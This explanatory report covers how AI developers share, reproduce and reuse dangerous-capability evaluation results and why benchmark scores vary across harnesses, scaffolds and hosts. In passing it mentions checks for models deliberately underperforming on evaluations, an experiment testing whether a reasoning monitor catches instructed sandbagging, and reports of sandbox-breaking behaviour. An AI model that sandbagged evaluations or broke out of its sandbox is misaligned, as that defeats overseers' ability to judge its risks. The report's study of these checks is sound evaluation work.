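# Reproducing and Reusing AI Capability Evaluation Results Across Developers

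## What would it mean to reuse an evaluation result?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and how strongly to protect it against misuse. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. Developers often run the same tests as their competitors, or close variants, yet seldom rely on a result that another organisation produced. Some of this duplication may be wasteful, but how much depends on what a result describes and what reusing it means.

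Several developers tie evaluations to decisions through a published safety policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that large developers commonly name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test models for them. The level of ability at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a High threshold for capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a Critical threshold for capability that could open unprecedented new ones.

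OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how evaluation results can lead to decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. By September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. In November, the company gave another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The thresholds may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its safety framework.

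The internal evaluations of Astra were first-party, because the model's developer ran them. In a third-party evaluation, someone independent of the developer, such as a government institute, runs the test. Both kinds of results can appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes its safety test results. Some of those tests take place well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour review before the company began using the model internally. The review included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability evaluations.

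### The main forms

The simplest form of evaluation is a question benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Developers can run a question benchmark fairly quickly, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that it often gives limited insight into what a model can do. In agent tasks, the model works over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, for example to find and exploit a flaw in a practice network. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model themselves and change their approach as they learn what works. A human uplift study measures how much the model helps people. One group of novices attempts a task, such as a sequence of laboratory steps, with access to the model, and another group attempts it without. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

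Some of these forms are easier to transfer between developers than others. A company willing to share a question file can send it to a competitor, but it cannot send its red-teamers' judgement, and an uplift study needs new participants each time. The tests that cost the most to rerun, where relying on someone else's result would save the most, therefore tend to be the hardest to run the same way twice.

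### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose Developer A has a benchmark of 200 questions about problems that come up in virology labs, and reports that its newest model scored 62%. Readers need to know quite a lot about how A got that score to understand what it measures.

The model checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training may continue after a test, so the checkpoint A tested can differ from the one A releases. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists facts that identify the system under test, which include its name, its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant.

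Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier (a second program that screens requests and answers). If A left them on, a refusal probably counted as a wrong answer, and the 62% is evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the model. With the safeguards off, the same score would be a better measure of what the model knows.

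The items are the 200 questions with their reference answers. The harness is the software that sends them to the model, collects its answers and computes the score. A may have written its own harness or adapted a ready-made package such as Inspect or Moonshot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, favours ready-made packages because home-made code introduces errors. A may also have used a scaffold, which is the code, tools and prompts around a model that let it act in several steps. For a virology quiz the scaffold might be just a search tool, but in an agent task it can account for much of the performance.

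Elicitation is A's effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. The International Network's guidance describes elicitation as a series of experiments, which evaluators should run on different items from those used for the reported score. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. If A followed that advice, its 62% score would be based on 40 to 60 of the benchmark's 200 questions.

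The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers. Free-text answers need a human expert or another language model with a marking scheme. Carro and colleagues add that a grading model should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output.

Once every answer is graded, A still has to choose a summary score. Suppose the model tries each question ten times and gets one question right on three of its tries. That question adds 0.3 to an average over attempts, 1 to a count of questions solved at least once, and 0 to a count by majority vote.

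A score of "62%" therefore describes one checkpoint under one set-up, and changing any part of either can change the score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that outcomes may depend substantially on the set-up now that developers increasingly deploy models with scaffolds, tools and memory. The meaning of "evaluation" also varies. The International Network uses it for a set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

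### Repetition, reproduction and replication

If someone doubts the 62%, A's own team can run the same test again with the same set-up, which is called repetition. A different team, perhaps at a government institute, can run the same test on the same checkpoint with A's set-up, which is called reproduction. The institute can also write its own virology questions and use its own harness and elicitation to see whether the model is still strong in virology. This is called replication, and it tests A's claim about the model more than A's number. A score of 48% in a replication with harder questions might well support A's conclusion, but the same score in a reproduction would suggest a mistake, an unrecorded difference in set-up or, if the test had few questions, chance.

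Research fields do not agree on these words, and some use "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted authors into those who make no distinction, those who call a rerun with the original data and code "reproduction", and those who call it "replication". The earliest direct swap she found was in a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning, whose author offered little justification beyond thinking it reasonable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, used "replicability" in its 2016 rules for a different team with the same set-up. In 2020 it swapped the two words to agree with other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, and the definitions in the previous paragraph match its current ones. In research on language software, *A Systematic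 Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction from replication by the data used: a second researcher who recomputes a result from the same input data and code reproduces it, and one who collects new data replicates it. This distinction is ambiguous for model testing, because the data could be the benchmark's questions or the model's answers. If they are the questions, running A's benchmark again is a reproduction. If they are the answers, every run collects new data, and only rescoring A's stored answers would count as reproduction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, adopts the National Academies'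 definition almost unchanged but refers to the same "model evaluation conditions". That wording seems to favour counting a fresh run on the same questions as reproduction.

Policy writing can use "replication" even more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of developers' policies, gave one developer 10% on its criterion for third-party replication because the developer said it might bring in external evaluators for an additional signal. But an external evaluator who runs an unrelated test has not replicated the developer's result. Stating the conditions of measurement is more useful than any choice of words. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) points out that, in the science of measurement, neither repeatability nor reproducibility means anything unless those conditions are known and stated.

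### Three things called reuse

Reuse means relying on an existing test or result for a new purpose. A second developer, B, that has its own model and has read A's report might do any of three things that people call reuse, and they save very different amounts of work.

B can borrow the test by running A's 200 questions on its own model. This always requires a new run, because A's 62% was measured on a different model. B saves the work of building the benchmark, which means finding virologists to write the questions, checking the answers, and measuring how well human experts do. The European Commission's chapter encourages developers to save work this way by recommending that they share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

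B may be able to cite the 62% instead of running the test itself, for example if it wants to build a product on A's model or print A's score next to its own. A does the same thing when it cites a government institute's finding about A's own model. Citing a result saves B work only if the test conditions match what B needs to know. If A tested with safeguards off and ten attempts per question, but B needs to know what a customer could extract in one attempt, B can't use the 62% and must run the test after all.

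Or B can extend the result to a different model. Suppose A has found, through an expensive uplift study, that its model gives novices little help with dangerous laboratory work. B's model looks weaker than A's, so B concludes that its model is at least as safe and doesn't run its own study. Nobody has measured how much B's model helps novices, so B's conclusion depends on an argument that the two models are alike in the ways that matter.

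Such arguments are accepted industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum calls them relative capability assessments and describes two versions. In the first, a developer shows that a new model is broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. In the second, the developer shows that the new model performs similarly to one that particular safeguards have made safe, and gives it similar safeguards. The Forum considers these assessments usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. By the same reasoning, they are least useful for the most capable model of its day, because no equally capable model has been tested.

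The European Commission's chapter is stricter about how alike the two models must be. B must not foresee any materially different way its model could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk, though minor increases are allowed if they add no material risk. B must also know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Extending a result therefore replaces the costly study, but B must still run benchmarks on its own model.

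B must also know the reference model well. The chapter assumes that developers know their own models this well. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters, which A is unlikely to give a competitor. This probably limits most extensions to a company's own earlier models. The permission can also lapse. If the reference model no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

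Someone citing a result can also extend it without anyone noticing. In comparisons of this kind, the chapter counts each version of a model as a separate model. If A tested a checkpoint from March and releases one from May, even A is relying on an argument that the two models are alike when it quotes 62% for the released model.

Complaints about duplicated testing often confuse these cases. Five developers that run one virology benchmark on five different models make five measurements, none of them redundant, although five teams that each wrote a nearly identical benchmark may well have wasted effort. A developer and an institute that run the same benchmark on the same checkpoint measure the same thing twice. Unless the second run was a check on the first, one could in principle have cited the other's result. Developers also have other reasons for not doing so. The chapter's remark that developers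 "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" can be misread in the same way. The measure that implements this principle covers only previous assessments of the same model, so it does not excuse B from testing its own model for whatever A has already tested for.

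## Which dangerous-capability tests do developers repeat?

In 2026, developers most clearly repeat one virology benchmark and a few public cyber benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Developers' tests overlap less for AI research, where OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on measurements of their own internal work.

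### The tests side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's biology, cyber and AI-research tests one by one. Anthropic released new models in June, September and November, so its tests appear in several cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes using the VCT to help judge whether the models had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four cyber tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises the company's evidence on AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers biology, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives the cyber scores of Argon's successor, Carbon.

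| Field | Developer and model | Tests, by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Public, adapted: ProtocolQA. Outside supplier: VCT (SecureBio), tacit-knowledge questions (Gryphon Scientific), virus-shell packaging (Dyno Therapeutics). In-house: TroubleshootingBench, three prediction tests on partners' unpublished data |
| Biology | Anthropic, several Claude models | Outside supplier: VCT, long-form virology tasks (with SecureBio). Human trials: creative biology uplift trial |
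| Biology | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Static evaluations, independent external tests |
| Cyber | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Public: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench. Outside supplier: three test suites from the security firm Irregular. In-house: Sandbox Bench, an updated ExploitBench, expert-supervised attacks on real software |
| Cyber | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Public: ExploitBench, ExploitGym. In-house: CVE Rediscovery and apparently OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 |
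| Cyber | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon, as Help Net Security reported | Public: SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym. Outside supplier: CWE-bench (Collinear). In-house: secure code generation, web penetration tests |
| AI research | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Public, adapted: PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised. In-house: debugging of OpenAI's experiments, KernelGen 1P, a NanoGPT training task |
| AI research | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | In-house: measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Outside body: external testing |

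Anthropic's executive summaries and the coverage of Carbon list only some of the tests each company ran, so a test missing from one of these rows may still be in use.

Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both fields. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no chemical-risk evaluations by Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. It also covered Meta's Llama 4, but those findings are of little use for judging Meta's newer Muse models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cyber and on manipulation. Except where noted, xAI tested the model as a single agent, although it can also run as several agents working together.

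The VCT, the biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic share, mostly informs decisions the companies have already made. OpenAI uses it for its High threshold, which in biology concerns helping novices create known threats, and already treats Astra as High. Anthropic uses it for CB-1 and already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities.

Only the next thresholds, which concern novel weapons, are still open, and developers test for them differently. OpenAI asks models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, using mostly unpublished data. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic's newest automated test for novel weapons is an RNA sequence design task introduced in May 2026. Anthropic also runs exercises with experts. In one, 13 of the 16 participants reported that they could not have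 finished within 16 hours without the model, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card.

### One virology test, several scores

Developers have used the VCT under more than one name. The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed it among Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4 as "Multimodal virology (VCT)". Anthropic used the heading "Multimodal virology" again in a card from February 2026. OpenAI calls it "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", and readers can recognize it as the same test only from the supplier, the 322 questions and the expert scores. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

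Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its indicative threshold.

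Astra scored 55.78% in OpenAI's run. OpenAI's written description doesn't mention any tools or give the number of attempts per question. The score is probably an average over several attempts, because 55.78% of the 322 questions is 179.6, which isn't a whole number. The grader matters less here than in most tests, because a program can compare the selected statements with the answer key.

How refusals are scored matters more. Astra declined some of the questions, and OpenAI also reports a score of 63.11% that counts every refusal as a success, which it treats as a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. SecureBio ran the VCT on a pre-release checkpoint of Astra with OpenAI's safeguard classifiers off. It excluded refused questions and got 57.8%.

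The two runs can be compared by adjusting OpenAI's score for refusals. If OpenAI's run scored every refusal as a failure, Astra refused 63.11 − 55.78 = 7.33% of the questions and scored 55.78 / 92.67, or about 60.2%, on the rest. That is 2.4 points above SecureBio's figure. The two teams may have used different checkpoints and prompts, so this is fairly close agreement, and SecureBio's run comes close to reproducing OpenAI's.

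Comparing Astra with a Claude model is harder. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, almost 8 points below Astra's 55.78%, but Astra's score changes by more than 7 points depending on how refusals are treated. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which model has more virology knowledge, unless Anthropic handled refusals as OpenAI did and used the same questions, scoring rule and number of attempts. The scores do support the rougher conclusion that both models are far above the experts' average and above OpenAI's 31% threshold.

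### Public cyber benchmarks

Each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges gives the model a known software flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must then develop an attack that runs code on a remote target. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved only if the model retrieves a hidden flag and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran version 1 of the benchmark, which keeps the model offline, and limited tokens (the units of text a model produces) but not time.

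Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported 54.8% for Google's Carbon and 42.4% for Astra. The gap is about 108 challenges, too many to explain by chance. It could still reflect different token limits, since OpenAI reports Astra's success rate as a function of tokens used. Google says it tested Carbon without guardrails, so its score measures capability.

The gap is much smaller on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in large programs. Carbon scored 88.2% and Astra scored 85.4%. OpenAI used the May 2026 version, which has 183 flaws in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers. On that version, 2.8 points is about five flaws. A later version adds Linux tasks, so a developer that used it would have run a different set of tasks. OpenAI also found that the public grader could not accurately trace an attack to its root cause, which limited how high scores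 could go, so it added an AI agent to audit each solution. It would be unwise to rank the two models on this benchmark without knowing which version and grader Google used.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark's 41 flaws even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so ExploitBench can no longer show whether another model is stronger. OpenAI also suspects contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. In response, OpenAI built an internal version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

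Some in-house tests closely resemble the public ones. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery measures how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities a model can find again, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. SEC-bench Pro tests much the same ability, so two teams may have built similar benchmarks separately. But Anthropic's set of vulnerabilities is ten times larger and may cover software that SEC-bench Pro leaves out.

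### Older benchmarks in new roles

Developers use several well-known benchmarks only in altered form. ProtocolQA, part of the public biology benchmark LAB-Bench, contains questions about how to fix faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI turned 108 of its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which it considers harder and more realistic, and then recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to provide a new human baseline. Astra scored 41.36%, below the experts' 80th-percentile score of 54%. Anthropic used a subset of LAB-Bench for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Even if that subset included ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice score would not be comparable with OpenAI's open-ended one.

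In its card, OpenAI uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, to test whether a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning would notice the model underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 of the questions, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The 84.8% is a control measurement for that experiment, and OpenAI does not use it to judge whether Astra crosses a biology threshold.

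OpenAI's cyber assessment of Astra does not include Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity challenges, and Cybench is not among the four tests that Anthropic names in its summary for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has stopped using its own capture-the-flag challenges and the public CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them.

OpenAI also alters a borrowed test of AI research ability, PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model can improve a smaller model through further training. OpenAI's Lite version uses 12 combinations of model and benchmark from the full suite and cuts the time limit from ten hours to five. A competitor that ran the full suite would therefore be scored on a different task.

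### Whose results developers cite

Most of this overlap consists of borrowed tests, which each developer still has to run on its own model.

Developers cite each other's results less often, and OpenAI's assessment of Astra's biological, cyber and AI-research capabilities includes no score measured by a competing developer. The closest example is the comparison of Google's Carbon with Astra, which lists Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* had already reported that figure when OpenAI released the model. A new run would be unlikely to produce exactly the same score, so whoever compiled the comparison probably copied it. Google still has to test its own model, even if a ranking includes a competitor's score.

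OpenAI uses some results from outside organizations instead of producing its own. It relies on Irregular for FrontierCyber, a test of attacks on real software and hardware, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It also took its human baseline for the VCT from SecureBio instead of recruiting virologists. That baseline remains usable because OpenAI kept SecureBio's questions and scoring rule, whereas the rewritten ProtocolQA needed new experts to set a baseline. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the VCT on Astra, so SecureBio's score saved OpenAI no work but did provide a check on its result.

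Anthropic reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached findings on Mythos 5.1 consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of AI-research risk. Competitors cannot check or reuse some other outside comparisons because the sources are not identified. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic cited an unnamed security firm as saying that every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Google's Chrome team compared Carbon's bug fixes with those of "another lab's large frontier model".

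Companies also apply results from one of their own models to another. OpenAI based its biology assessment of Astra partly on previous laboratory uplift studies, and acknowledged that further studies might change its conclusion. Anthropic ran its tests on Opus 5.5 and found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. It then noted that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. Applying the earlier results seems reasonable here because Anthropic knows both models well and tested the new one.

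Extending a result from one model to another can also count against a developer. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and thezvi connects this figure with an internal model other than Mythos 5.2. He considers the two models close enough in ability for the estimate to undermine Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross a threshold for AI research. His objection depends on how similar the models are, which Anthropic can judge much better than its readers can.

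### Tests that stay out of public view

Published documents give only a lower bound on how many tests developers repeat. A company can run a competitor's benchmark and, without outsiders knowing, leave out the score because it is unflattering, uninformative or too sensitive. Even long reports can omit important details. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page report, thezvi complains that many scores came without enough information to interpret them.

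Cyber tests on real software are especially hard to compare. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, but OpenAI withholds the names of the affected software because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. In separate tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and gained higher privileges on an operating system, but OpenAI names neither product. Anthropic tests its models on Firefox, so readers can't tell whether the two companies tested the same browser.

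## Why does the same test give different scores?

Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get scores 15 points apart. This happened in 2023 with Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the harness, the software that runs the benchmark. One harness gave the model 63.7% and another gave it 48.8%. Someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B, tested it with the second harness, and compared the result with the score from the first could have wrongly concluded that the training had failed.

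Both harnesses worked as their programmers intended. In other cases one of the scores is wrong, and readers who see only the two numbers can't tell which has happened. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for causes by rerunning three small open models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks and published results. They compared the official scores with their own question by question. They could explain the largest disagreements, which arose at different stages of a run.

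### Items and prompts

HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark tests whether a model can tell that two product listings describe the same product. Batzner and colleagues could not compare the official run with the rerun on this benchmark because the two runs drew different examples. Both runs followed the same procedure, but the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order.

Scores can also differ because some test items were left out. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, OpenAI left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems when evaluating its o3 and o4-mini models, because it had trouble with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of the remaining 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

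Prompts vary even more, because most harnesses have their own wording. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four choices each. The implementations differed in their instructions, how the model should mark its final answer, and the default sampling settings. When Epoch tried several prompts and settings on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But runs with one unchanged implementation varied about as much, so the experiment is no evidence that the wording mattered.

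Wording probably matters more in agent tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, reports that agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded the request.

### Sampling settings and limits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into picking the next one, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable token. Harnesses have different default temperatures, and Epoch AI uses the default of each model's programming interface (API), so the models it tests may not all run at the same temperature.

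Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, because doing so can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions from one third to one. At a temperature of one, its average score is 67%. At zero, it always answers correctly where its chance was better than even and always answers incorrectly elsewhere, so the average rises to 75% even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

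Setting the temperature to zero does not make agents repeatable either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that scores still varied between runs, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

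Many recent models have another setting, reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts and can affect scores far more than temperature. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the organisation's standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With reasoning off it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort, so a reader couldn't safely guess the score at one setting from the scores at neighbouring settings.

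Limits on tokens, time and computing power can stop a model before it finishes. Epoch AI found that the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and that some companies hosting the model allowed fewer. If a harness marks a truncated answer as wrong, the score depends partly on the limit.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how memory and processor limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed for infrastructure reasons. With no limit, 0.5% failed for those reasons, and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points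 higher.

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models first install a large collection of Python packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can succeed. A token limit on a cyber test such as ExploitGym probably has a similar effect, favouring models that find an attack with fewer tokens.

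Extra memory raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### Scaffolds

ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups that it calls harnesses, although the important difference between them is in the scaffold. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and a process called compaction condenses the history when it grows long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

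Those two scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in the other. At low effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. Reasoning effort therefore made a large difference in the first scaffold and almost none in the second.

An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in showing that low scores understate its models' abilities, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra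 later showed a gap in the same direction.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made the same mistake and explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The improvement is still very large, but the mismatched comparison added 37 points to it.

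Batzner and colleagues collected results for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published research. These results suggest that each scaffold does not add a fixed number of points, so readers cannot simply subtract its effect.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 scores far above Opus 4.1 with Claude Code but below it with CORE-Agent. These percentages fit a benchmark of 45 tasks. If that is the size, Opus 4.1's lead with CORE-Agent is only four tasks and could be chance, while Opus 4.5's lead with Claude Code is 16 tasks and much less likely to be. A developer that tested both models only with CORE-Agent would have missed most of what Opus 4.5 could do.

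Epoch AI reports smaller but still substantial effects on SWE-bench Verified. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%.

### Serving platforms

Evaluators usually access a model over the internet through a company that hosts it, and that company's software can change the model's answers before the harness receives them. In one HELM benchmark, the official records for Pythia, one of the three models that Batzner and colleagues reran, contained only empty completions, which all scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia on their own machines, it produced answers and got a low but non-zero score, so the official zero was not a reliable measure of the model.

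Epoch AI found many such faults when it ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. The reasoning-effort setting was lost on the way to Amazon's hosting service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. In this experiment, Epoch counted a technical error as a wrong answer if several retries failed, which it does not normally do for published scores. Epoch also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem for outside evaluators, who are under the most pressure to report a score soon after a release.

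The API can also change the score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own API and a widely used standard one. A developer testing its own model can choose the API that suits the model and dedicate hardware to the test. Anthropic points out that external evaluators can't easily dedicate hardware. It also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but it has not measured the effect.

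### Graders and scoring rules

The 15-point gap on MMLU came mainly from differences in scoring. In the HELM harness, the model had to produce the letter of the right answer. The benchmark's original code took whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have written some other word. The leaderboard used a harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, 63.6% with the original code and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

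The choice of method also changed which model came first. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon-40B by 63.7% to 57.1% with HELM but lost by 48.8% to 52.7% with EleutherAI's harness. Some weaker models scored higher with EleutherAI's harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, rose from 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, to 33.3%. EleutherAI's harness later adopted a method close to the original.

Even when two programs agree exactly on how well a model did, they can report it in different units. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The formula is

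perplexity = e^(L/N),

where L is the total prediction loss over the text and N is the number of units in it. Batzner and colleagues compared a script that counts tokens with a harness that counts words. With the same L, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B had 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. OPT therefore looks twice as bad as Llama by one measure and 1.4 times as bad by the other, because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

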